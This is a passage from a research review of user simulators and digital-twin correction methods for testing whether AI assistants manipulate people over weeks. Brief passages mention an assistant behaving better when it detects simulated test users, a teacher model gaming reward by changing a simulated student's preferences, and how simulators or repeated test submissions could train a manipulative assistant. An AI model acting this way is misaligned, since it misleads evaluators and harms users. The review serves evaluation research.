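The test may overstate the gain because 530 of the 600 profiles drew on the conversation the simulator was imitating. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations from that conversation but kept the commands. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles, played both sides of the new conversations and judged the results.

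### Learning what a person would think

A simulator can copy someone's tone but get their opinion wrong. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, found that models trained to imitate people's replies often took the opposite position to the real person. They therefore trained a simulator to infer a person's state of mind as well as write a reply:

1. The model reads a profile of the user and something to respond to, such as a news report. It describes the user's state in one of six respects: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance or way of communicating.
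2. A judge model scores how well several such descriptions fit the person's real reply.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely. The model also earns rewards for full replies that make the same points as the real ones.

The data contain about 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews, emails and chats with AI assistants. HumanLM's replies averaged 13.2 on a 0-to-100 scale of how well they matched the real ones, compared with 10.4 for the alternative with the best average. HumanLM scored on average 16.3% higher than the best alternative on each dataset.

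The gain was much smaller on chats with assistants, the setting closest to a manipulation test, where HumanLM scored 6.08 and the best alternative scored 5.83. UserLM scored only 2.47, below the 3.90 scored by the untrained model that HumanLM was built from, so its human style did not help it make the points that people made.

Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and compare their reply with three simulated ones. Participants judged HumanLM's reply the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The paper gives two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of participants who found HumanLM's reply at least mostly similar to their own.

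These gains concern opinions and emotions in single replies. The judge inferred beliefs from what people wrote, and nobody asked the writers what they believed. HumanLM also generates a new state for each reply, so nothing in the method makes beliefs in one session depend on those in the previous one. Training it to simulate how people change their minds would require data from people who stated their beliefs before and after encountering an argument.

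### Reacting to a bad assistant

A useful simulated user has to notice when an assistant does badly. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), the assistant was supposed to produce image files but delivered none, and the simulated user still called the result "perfect".

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) at Google designed a test for this in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. About a fifth of the tasks used a deliberately bad version with weakened search and instructions to be unhelpful and confusing. People reported frustration more often with the bad version (0.16 against 0.06 on the study's scale) and satisfaction less often (0.23 against 0.38).

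The researchers then built two simulators using only conversations with the good recommender and had them talk to the bad one. The first looked up three similar human conversations before each message, and the second was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on the human data. Both showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations. Their reactions were closer to people's than those of a simulator that had only a prompt.

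This gain is the most relevant to testing a new assistant, because the simulators had to respond to one that was absent from their data. But people have obvious reasons to complain about a bad recommender, and they may be pleased with a manipulative assistant even as it harms them. The second version of the dataset, described in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), adds ten recommender personas, but the setting is still shopping.

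The measure of frustration is also weak. A judge model estimated frustration from the simulated conversations, but its estimates for the human conversations correlated only weakly with participants' own ratings (Kendall's tau of about 0.17), and human outsiders did no better. The test can therefore show that simulated users express frustration in the same situations as people, but transcripts reveal little about what an individual feels.

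The simulators also remained easy to recognise. On average, a classifier gave their conversations a 0.004 probability of being human. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) similarly reports that a simple classifier distinguished 24 simulators from people with 91% to 99.6% accuracy. If the assistant under test can also tell them apart, it might behave better in the test than it does with people.

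### Making the assistant earn disclosure

Simulated users often reveal personal information before an assistant has done anything to earn their trust. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) address this with a disclosure gate, a set of rules that limits what the simulated user may reveal. The user starts at level 0, and the assistant cannot see the level.

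| Level | What the assistant must do | What the user may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Facts |
| 1 | Ask a relevant open question, or let the subject continue naturally | Facts |
| 2 | Reflect or name the user's feeling accurately, without judging it or rushing to give advice | Feelings |
| 3 | Keep doing so for at least two exchanges in a row | Feelings |
| 4 | Accept a feeling the user has shared, without avoiding it or lecturing | Deep vulnerabilities |

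The gate allows the simulated user to disclose something but does not require it. Suppose a user at level 4 begins to talk about a fear of being abandoned. If the assistant lectures, the user drops to level 3 and becomes guarded about that fear. The assistant can earn back level 4, but the user may still avoid the subject. A bland reply drops the user further, to level 1. A tester would want evidence that people withdraw like this before relying on that rule.

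The simulator learned from real chats with a companion app and synthetic chats that followed the gate's rules. Liu and colleagues counted the simulated users who shared feelings with a good companion but not with one that broke their personal limits, then subtracted those who did the reverse. As a share of all simulated users, the difference was 0.61 after training on synthetic chats alone and 0.08 after training on real chats alone. The tendency to hold back therefore came from the designers' rules. The real chats may have been a poor source for it, because only 2.3% of the rated ones showed a good companion.

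In 999 sessions with real people, deeper disclosures appeared more often after the corresponding gate had opened. But the assistant's progress through the gates did not reliably predict how much a person eventually disclosed. The association was 0.49 when one judge rated both sides of the conversation, but fell to 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero, when separate judge calls rated each side. Liu and colleagues also note that people may open up to an AI more readily than to another person, which the gate does not represent.

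The gate affects test results. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses it to compare companion assistants. When the researchers removed each persona's gate information from the simulator's training, at least one of 12 assistants moved three places in the ranking, compared with one place when they repeated the original test. The released simulator reproduced the original ranking with a correlation of 0.993, but another gated simulator had produced that ranking, so the agreement doesn't show how people would rank the assistants.

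In a manipulation test, the gate could help show whether an assistant obtains private information by appearing to care. *CompanionBench* treats earned disclosure as a sign of good companionship, but a manipulator could earn it with the same sympathetic replies, so the tester would also have to measure what the assistant does with the information.

### Difficult users and caricatures

Telling a simulator to be difficult is easier than training it to be, but the model may exaggerate the instruction. Zhu and colleagues call this directive amplification. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions such as sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. Across the customer-service tasks, instructions about behaviour raised the share of GPT-5-mini's messages with frustrated language from 2.1% to 16.7% and more than doubled its average message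 length, but they hardly changed GPT-4o's messages.

Removing these instructions raised the assistant's average success on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the instructions made the tasks artificially difficult. Some of the difficulty could be realistic, though, because an upset customer may be harder to help. Zhu and colleagues did not test people in either condition.

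A simulated user that exaggerates distress could make a companion look safer in a manipulation test, since open distress may trigger safeguards that a hint would not. Examples of real messages can limit this exaggeration. The profiles in *RealUserSim* pair each command with messages from a real person, which show the model how strongly to express a trait. To simulate distress this way, a tester would need messages from people with different levels of it, including those who hide it.

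*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes an automated search for difficult simulated users. A program repeatedly changes the simulator's strategy to make the assistant fail, while judge models reject users who become implausible or abandon their goal. On retail tasks, this reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimated chance of succeeding four times in a row from 32% to 10%. The method can find weaknesses a designer would miss, but because it searches for the worst case, it can't show how common such users are.

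### Consistency against change

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to stop simulated users from abandoning their personas. Simulated patients with depression, for instance, tended to seem cured after a few turns. The researchers had models generate conversations, and a judge model marked each of the simulated user's lines as consistent with the persona (1) or inconsistent (0). Reinforcement learning then rewarded consistent lines. The score for a conversation is

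C = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ),

where T is the number of lines, P is the persona, rₜ is line t, and J is the judge's mark. Training raised the score by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% in mental-health conversations and 20.6% in lessons. It remained high in conversations of up to 60 turns. The training used no human conversations. People only rated consistency, both to check the judge and to evaluate ten conversations from the trained models, where their ratings supported the improvement.

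This reward conflicts with the purpose of a manipulation test. Suppose a persona rejects a false health claim, but the assistant changes the user's mind after eight of the user's 20 lines. If the other 12 lines express the new belief, the user scores 0.4. A user who never changes their mind scores 1. Training would favour the second user even if most people would have accepted the claim. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes.

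Simulated users can also be too inconsistent. In earlier work, a simulated student readily adopted whatever learning style was easiest to teach, so the teacher model could earn rewards by changing the student's preferences instead of teaching well. Consistency training might prevent this, but it could also make the simulated student resist persuasion that would work on a real one.

As with the corrections for persona drift, the reward could cover only traits that the assistant should not affect. The model would still have to learn how much belief, trust and dependence should change. If 30% of people accept a claim after a given conversation, training could reward a group of simulated users when about 30% of them accept it. The Bayesian target in PersuasionTrace avoids the conflict by keeping beliefs outside the language model, but the formula that sets how fast those beliefs change also needs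 checking against people.

### No validation over several sessions

None of these projects compared simulated users with people over several sessions.

| Approach | What improved | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| UserLM | Wording, pacing and when to stop | One conversation |
| *RealUserSim* | Style and pacing | One conversation |
| HumanLM | Opinions and emotions | One reply |
| *ConvApparel* simulators | Reactions to a worse assistant | One shopping task |
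| Disclosure gate | Holding back until the assistant earns trust | One conversation |
| Consistency training | Stability of the persona | One conversation of up to 60 turns |

Some of the data could support limited tests. About a third of the users in *RealUserSim* (roughly 2,500 people) had more than one conversation. Researchers could build a profile from a person's first conversation and check whether it predicts how they behave in later ones. In *ConvApparel*, each participant received four tasks, each with a one-in-five chance of going to the bad recommender, so about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴) should have encountered it at least once. If the data preserve the order of the tasks, researchers could check whether a bad experience made people less patient in the next task and whether simulated users reacted the same way. Neither dataset tracks a belief or dependence over weeks, so these tests would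 not answer the main question about manipulation.

### A simulator that could train a manipulator

A faithful simulator of susceptible people could also help someone build a manipulative assistant. Developers already train assistants on simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train assistants, changing only the simulator, and measured how well each assistant worked with real people. A malicious developer could use the same method but reward the assistant for increasing simulated users' false beliefs, spending or dependence.

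Errors in current simulators may offer some protection against assistants that use them to practise manipulation. An assistant that practised on the ordinary simulators in PersuasionTrace might learn to repeat one sentence, which would probably work less well on people. A simulator that responded as susceptible people do would remove this protection, and an assistant could practise on thousands of simulated people before talking to a real person.

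The published risk statements do not address use by manipulators. Naous and colleagues note that detectors struggle to recognise UserLM's text as machine-written, and they planned to release the model publicly. Meshi and colleagues describe a small, long-term risk that people could use realistic synthetic conversations for unintended purposes. A model that mainly imitates style gives a manipulator little help, so the larger concern is a future simulator that researchers have validated against the way vulnerable people change.

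The developers of such a simulator could keep it private and score assistants that outside testers submit. But someone could use those scores to train a more manipulative assistant, by submitting thousands of slightly different versions and keeping the most manipulative one each time. The developers would therefore need to limit the number of tests and check who was running them.

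## Correcting simulated runs with a small human cohort

Nobody has yet shown that simulated users change over weeks as people do, but a developer may be able to measure a simulator's error and correct for it. People in a small cohort, followed over time, use the same assistant as their digital twins. The developer subtracts the people's average result from the twins' average, then subtracts that difference from the result of a much larger simulation.

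*Validating language models as study participants* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recommends this kind of correction over the usual way of validating simulators. A simulator that matches people on some tasks may be far off on related ones, so its past successes are weak evidence for a new result. A correction instead uses human data on the outcome the developer wants to estimate.

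### How the correction works

Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference. Suppose 150 people use an assistant for four weeks, and their belief in a false claim rises by an average of 10 points. Simulated twins of these people also use it, and their belief rises by 14 points, overshooting by 4. Among 5,000 more twins, built from other members of the same population, the average rise is 15 points. Subtracting the 4-point overshoot gives a corrected estimate of 11 points.

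The estimate is 11 points, rather than the cohort's own 10, because the cohort's twins shifted one point less than the other twins. People in the cohort may be slightly less susceptible than the population, in which case 11 is the better figure. But the twins are evidence of this only if those that shift most belong to the people who shift most, and otherwise the extra point is noise.

A tuned version of the method therefore gives the twins a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

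estimate = Y + λ(P − C)

Y is the average outcome for the people in the cohort, C the average for their twins, and P the average for the pool of other twins. In the example, a weight of 1 applies the full correction and gives 11 points, a weight of 0.2 gives 10.2, and a weight of 0 leaves the human average unchanged.

The best weight is the one that leaves the least random error. If the pool is so large that its average has almost no random error, the variance of the estimate is

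(σ² − 2λρστ + λ²τ²) / n

where n is the number of people, σ and τ are the standard deviations of the outcome among people and twins, and ρ is the correlation between each person's outcome and their twin's. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ/τ, which leaves σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. The cohort is then as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) people without twins, a number known as the effective sample size. For a pool of only N twins, the formulas in Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, replace ρ² with ρ²/(1 + n/N).

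| Correlation between people and twins | Effective size of a 150-person cohort, unlimited twins | With 1,500 twins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 152 | 151 |
| 0.2 | 156 | 156 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 163 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 194 |
| 0.7 | 294 | 270 |
| 0.9 | 789 | 569 |

In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, digital twins built from over 500 answers had an average correlation of about 0.20 with people. At that correlation, a simulation of any size adds the equivalent of six people to a cohort of 150, while at 0.7 it nearly doubles the cohort's effective size.

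Using the wrong weight can make the estimate less precise than using no twins. If ρ is 0.2 and the twins vary as much as people do, a weight of 1 raises the variance of the estimate by 60%, so the 150 people give only as much precision as 94 would without twins.

### What the method requires

The correction removes any error that the cohort's twins and the pool share, so the twins do not have to be accurate on average. But the cohort's twins and the pool must represent the same population. The simplest way to ensure this is to have a large group of people fill in the questionnaires and then choose the cohort from them at random. A pool of invented personas would not work unless it happened to match that population. Each extra twin therefore needs data from a real person.

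The developer must also build and run all the twins in the same way, with the same model, prompt and kinds of information. This rules out some changes that would make the cohort's twins more realistic, such as having them open the app on the days when their human counterparts did. The people on whom the pool's twins are based never used the app, so those twins would have to follow some other schedule. The difference between the two groups of twins would then partly reflect their different schedules.

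### Mixed-subjects designs

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply prediction-powered inference to social science experiments. They treat people's responses as the gold standard and language-model predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. They also show how to calculate the best mix of the two, given that predictions are cheaper but less informative.

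A manipulation test usually measures the difference between a suspect assistant and a neutral one. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that corrects each condition separately and then subtracts one result from the other. It can weight the simulated twins differently in each condition, which would help if they tracked people well with a neutral assistant but poorly with a manipulative one. It can also use predictions for the same twin under both conditions, which reduces the number of twins needed because differences between twins partly cancel out.

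Van Loon and Kanopka illustrate the savings with a $5,000 budget, at $5 per person and one cent per prediction. Without twins, the budget pays for 1,000 people. Splitting it between 970 people and 7,500 twins, with two predictions per twin, gives the precision of about 1,900 people. But van Loon and Kanopka generated the example's data themselves, with correlations of about 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other. At a correlation of 0.2, the same split would give the precision of at most 1,010 people, hardly more than the 1,000 without twins. A twin in a month-long test would also cost more than a cent or two, because it has to hold a conversation every day.

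### A test of whether twins can replace people

Wang and colleagues tested how many human participants could be replaced with digital twins. They used 12 two-condition experiments from the *Twin-2K-500* dataset and the twins that the dataset's creators had made with GPT-4.1-mini.

How much precision twins add to an experiment depends on how well their shifts correlate with people's within each condition. Suppose a manipulative assistant raises belief by 10 points on average in both people and twins. Within each condition, individual shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points among people and 5 among twins, and a person's shift is uncorrelated with their twin's. The correlation across both conditions together is still 0.32 because people and twins both score higher with the manipulative assistant, but the twins add no precision.

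The table shows five of the experiments, with effects in standard deviations.

| What differed between conditions | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes described as losses or gains | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Benefit stated as 98% or as 500 lives | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |
| Policy scenario mirrored politically | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 |
| Money already spent or not | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
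| High or low number shown before an estimate | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |

The twins came fairly close to the human effect in the experiment on losses and gains but barely predicted which people responded most. They predicted individuals best in an experiment where their average effect went in the wrong direction. Across all 12 experiments, the median correlation was 0.028.

Wang and colleagues then supposed that a study had recruited only 90% of the people it planned. Making up for the missing 10% with twins requires a correlation above 0.32, because ρ² must exceed the missing share. The threshold rises to 0.5 if a quarter are missing and 0.71 if half are. They repeated this test 500 times for each experiment at its original size, and the twins never made up the shortfall.

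In a smaller version with 114 of the planned 128 people, the experiment with the highest correlation passed the threshold in 17.8% of repetitions. That is about what chance would produce, because a true correlation of 0.26 can easily measure 0.33 in a sample of 114. In the repetitions that passed, the twins reduced the variance by 2.9%, but making up for the 14 missing people required a 10.9% reduction.

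These twins came from an older, small model, and their personas contained little that was directly relevant to some of the tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore tried six models on a 2020 study in which 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans guessed how hostile the other party was towards them. A person's party is directly relevant to that guess, and correlations improved, to an average of 0.22 for GPT-5.4. The table shows how much the twins would have improved precision with a cohort of 115.

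| Model | Average correlation | Reduction in variance with the best weight | Reduction with a weight estimated from the 115 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.222 | 6.0% | −7.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.190 | 4.1% | −1.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.187 | 6.9% | −17.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.111 | 2.2% | −308.1% |

Negative figures mean the twins made the estimate less precise. Wang and colleagues used the whole human sample to find the best weight, but a developer with 115 people would not have that sample. When they estimated the weight from only 115 people, error in the weight reduced precision by more than the twins improved it. The losses are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary cohort study, because the pool consisted of twins from *Twin-2K-500*, a different group of people. The gap between the two groups' simulated answers multiplies any error in the weight.

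The correction was much better at removing bias. With 115 people, it reduced the average gap between GPT-4.1-mini's results and the human results from 46.6 to 7.3 points. But most of that improvement came from the human answers, which the developer would have had without any twins.

Twins with low correlations can still help with screening, even if they can't make a human trial smaller. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploratory research, such as screening, from confirmatory research, which has to support a claim about people.

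### Correlation of the change

A multi-session test usually measures how much a person has changed since the start. A twin can predict the person's final beliefs very well without predicting that change at all.

Suppose people's starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, and their changes over a month have a standard deviation of 10. A developer gives each twin its person's real starting belief and then adds a random change with a standard deviation of 5. The twins' final beliefs correlate with people's at 0.91, so the twins let 150 people estimate the average final belief about as precisely as nearly 880 people would alone. That gain comes entirely from the starting ratings, which the developer already had. The twins' changes have a correlation of 0 with people's changes, so they add no precision to the estimate of the average change.

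Some change is predictable from the starting belief alone, so twins should predict change better than a simple regression on the starting rating, age and previous use of chatbots. Prediction-powered inference works with predictions from any source, so if the regression does as well as the twins, the developer can use it instead and avoid paying for the simulation.

Day-to-day variation in people's ratings limits the gain even from perfect twins. If true changes have a standard deviation of 8 points and the noise in each measured change has a standard deviation of 7, the correlation between twins' predictions and measured changes can't exceed about 0.75. At that limit, a cohort of 150 would give about the same precision as 345 people without twins.

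The method does little to improve estimates of rare harms. If 5% of users become dependent, a cohort of 150 will contain seven or eight of them on average, and the estimated rate will have a standard error of 1.78 percentage points. Simulated twins whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 with the participants' outcomes would reduce that to 1.74.

A developer also has to measure the correction again at each time point. The fast simulator from the earlier example overshoots by about 7 points after five sessions and 10 points after twenty for users who start 60 points from the assistant's position. A developer who stopped measuring people after session 5 and kept subtracting 7 would get an estimate about 3 points too high at session 20.

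### Predicting results for which there are no human data

Prediction-powered inference needs human results for the assistant under test, so a developer cannot use it to clear a new assistant that no person has tried. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, address a similar problem in surveys, where they predict people's answers to a question that nobody has asked them yet. Their main method has two steps:

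1. Fit a rule that predicts the twins' answers to the new question from their answers to older ones.
2. Apply this rule to people's real answers to the older questions.

The twins' answers can be wrong as long as their answers to different questions are related in a similar way to people's. For instance, twins might rate every film too highly, but if those that like one thriller also like another, the rule can still work for real viewers.

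Fan and colleagues tested this on 500 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, with twins built from each user's ratings of other films. They hid people's ratings of one film at a time and predicted them. The twins' own ratings had a correlation of 0.349 with people's. Adding people's ratings of up to 249 more films to the prompt raised this to 0.406, and using them in the two-step method raised it to 0.516. The typical error was still 96% of the standard deviation of real ratings, so the predictions were only slightly better than giving every user the film's average.

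On *Twin-2K-500*, Fan and colleagues tried ten versions of the method on twins built in 13 ways. The best version improved the correlation for every kind of twin, by 11% to 417%. The largest gain was for fine-tuned twins, whose correlation rose from 0.058 to 0.299, the highest after correction. In prediction-powered inference, a correlation of 0.299 would make estimates from 150 people about as precise as estimates from 165. Three of the ten versions did worse than the uncorrected twins in some cases.

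The results were better for whole populations. If the developer knows only what percentage of people gave each answer to the older questions, *SYN-DIGITS* gives some twins more weight until the simulated percentages match. It also adds imaginary respondents, each of whom always chooses the same answer, to cover answers that twins rarely give. For *Toy Story*, two-thirds of the uncorrected twins gave four stars and none gave five, although a quarter of real users gave five. The weighted population included five-star ratings. Across films and opinion questions, this method cut the distance between simulated and human distributions by 46–57%.

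A developer could treat past assistants as the older questions and a new assistant as the new question. The rule would then use how people changed with the earlier assistants to predict how they would change with the new one. But this requires the same people to have used many assistants, and the theory behind *SYN-DIGITS* works best when the prediction draws a little on each of many older questions. A month-long trial could hardly test more than a few assistants per person. An assistant with a new way of manipulating people might also have effects unlike any combination of earlier ones. Fan and colleagues tested only structured answers such as ratings, not conversations or changes over time, and they note that the method cannot help if the twins' answers are unrelated to those of the people they represent.

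### A cohort study

A study of one assistant could begin with 2,000 people who answer the same questionnaires and rate the same beliefs. Researchers would choose 400 of them at random and assign half to the assistant under test and half to a neutral one for four weeks. The other 1,600 would take no further part, but their simulated twins would form the pool. All 2,000 twins would go through both conditions. Participants in trials such as those by Kirk and colleagues could also serve as the cohort if the researchers had collected enough data about them beforehand and could still recruit a matching pool.

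The cohort would answer questions on this schedule:

| Time | Measurements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Belief, trust, dependence on any chatbot, social contact | Gives the starting point |
| Day before the first session | Same questions | Shows how much answers vary without the assistant |
| End of weeks 1, 2 and 4 | Same questions, plus how often people accept answers without checking | Gives a separate correction for each point in time |
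| Four weeks after the last session | Same questions | Shows which changes last |

The researchers would fix the simulator's model, prompt and memory settings before the first session. If they want to compare prompts, they should use a separate pilot group, since choosing the prompt that best fits the cohort would make the twins look better than they are. Wang and colleagues recommend including anyone used for such choices in the total cost. A pilot of 100 people estimates a correlation with a standard error of about 0.1, which is enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.7 but not from 0.3. If the pilot correlation is close to 0.2, the money for the twins would be better spent on more participants.

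Setting the weight using the same people whose results it adjusts can also bias the estimate. Van Loon and Kanopka's software deals with this by splitting the cohort in half and using each half to set the weight for the other. The researchers could also set aside 50 people from each condition and publish a corrected prediction for them before looking at their results. This would show whether the stated margin of error was realistic.

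Dropout can bias the correction. Suppose 40 of the 200 people who use the assistant stop answering questions. The twins overshoot by 4 points for those who remain and by 10 points for those who leave, perhaps because the people got bored but their twins did not. The average overshoot is 5.2 points, but the researchers can measure only the 4-point overshoot among those who remain, so their corrected estimate is 1.2 points too high no matter how many twins they add. The best protection is to keep surveying people who have stopped using the assistant, and to pay them for answering questions rather than for chatting. The researchers could also give more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who left, but this works only if the recorded characteristics explain why people leave.

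### When a model changes

If the simulator changes, the old correction no longer applies. In the study of political hostility, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4 cut the average error from 44.8 to 23.3 points, so a correction measured with the older model would be off by at least 21 points on average with the newer one. But the human results would still be valid, so the researchers could build new twins from the saved questionnaires, run them with the same version of the assistant and recalculate the correction without recruiting anyone.

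If the assistant changes, the human results apply to an earlier version. The developer could test whether the old correction still holds with a small new cohort, but this would detect only large changes. Suppose the difference between a person's result and their twin's has a standard deviation of 12 points. With 200 people in the original cohort and 50 in the new one, the change in the average error would have a standard error of 1.9 points, so the developer could reliably detect only a change of about 5 points or more. A full cohort would be safer after a major update or one that affects how the assistant handles emotional conversations.

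### From mild to strong influence

The most difficult limit is that researchers can ethically expose a human cohort only to mild influence, while developers most need to know about the effects of strong manipulation. A correction measured under mild influence may not hold under strong manipulation.

Suppose researchers test an assistant at three permitted strengths. People shift by 2, 4 and 6 points, and their twins shift by 3, 6 and 9. At a much greater strength, which only the twins may face, the twins shift by 30 points. Since the twins moved 1.5 times as far as people each time, the developer could divide 30 by 1.5 and predict that people would shift by 20. But the three human results are also compatible with other outcomes at that strength: people might become suspicious and shift by less than 6 points, or they might give in completely and shift by 50.

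A trend can reverse even within the permitted range. In the UK trial of warm and cold chatbots, attachment peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5, so extrapolating from doses up to that point would have wrongly predicted a further rise.

Adding more twins would narrow the prediction's margin of error without making the prediction more reliable, because the margin covers only random variation among people and twins. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they applied a correction from one group of people to another. They had no human results for the second group, so they could not check whether the corrected estimates were accurate. A developer who extrapolates to strong manipulation should therefore report results under several assumptions about how the simulator's error grows.

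A developer can partly check an extrapolation by holding back the results for the strongest permitted influence, predicting them from the milder conditions, and comparing the two. If the prediction fails, the developer has no basis for extrapolating beyond the tested range, and even a successful prediction supports only a small step beyond it.

Researchers can also separate the strength of a tactic from the harm it could do. With participants' consent, an assistant could press hard for a claim about an imaginary country, or press gently on a real belief about health. Suppose gentle pressure shifts people by 2 points on the imaginary claim and 1 point on the real belief, and strong pressure shifts them by 8 points on the imaginary claim. Strong pressure on the real belief, which is not tested on people, might then shift them by 7 points if the effects add (8 + 1 − 2), or by 4 if they multiply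 (8 × 1/2). Researchers can test simulated twins on all four combinations, and the twins' result for the one not tested on people deserves some weight if they match people on the other three.

This approach does not work for dependence, because an assistant that makes people dependent harms them whatever they talk about. The best available evidence may come from following people who already use a companion that pleads or makes threats when they try to leave, like some of those described to Chen and Hiniker. Researchers would not have to expose anyone to new harm, though they would need to offer help to participants in distress. But these users chose their companions and stayed with them, so comparing them with other people could confuse the companion's effect with their reasons for staying.
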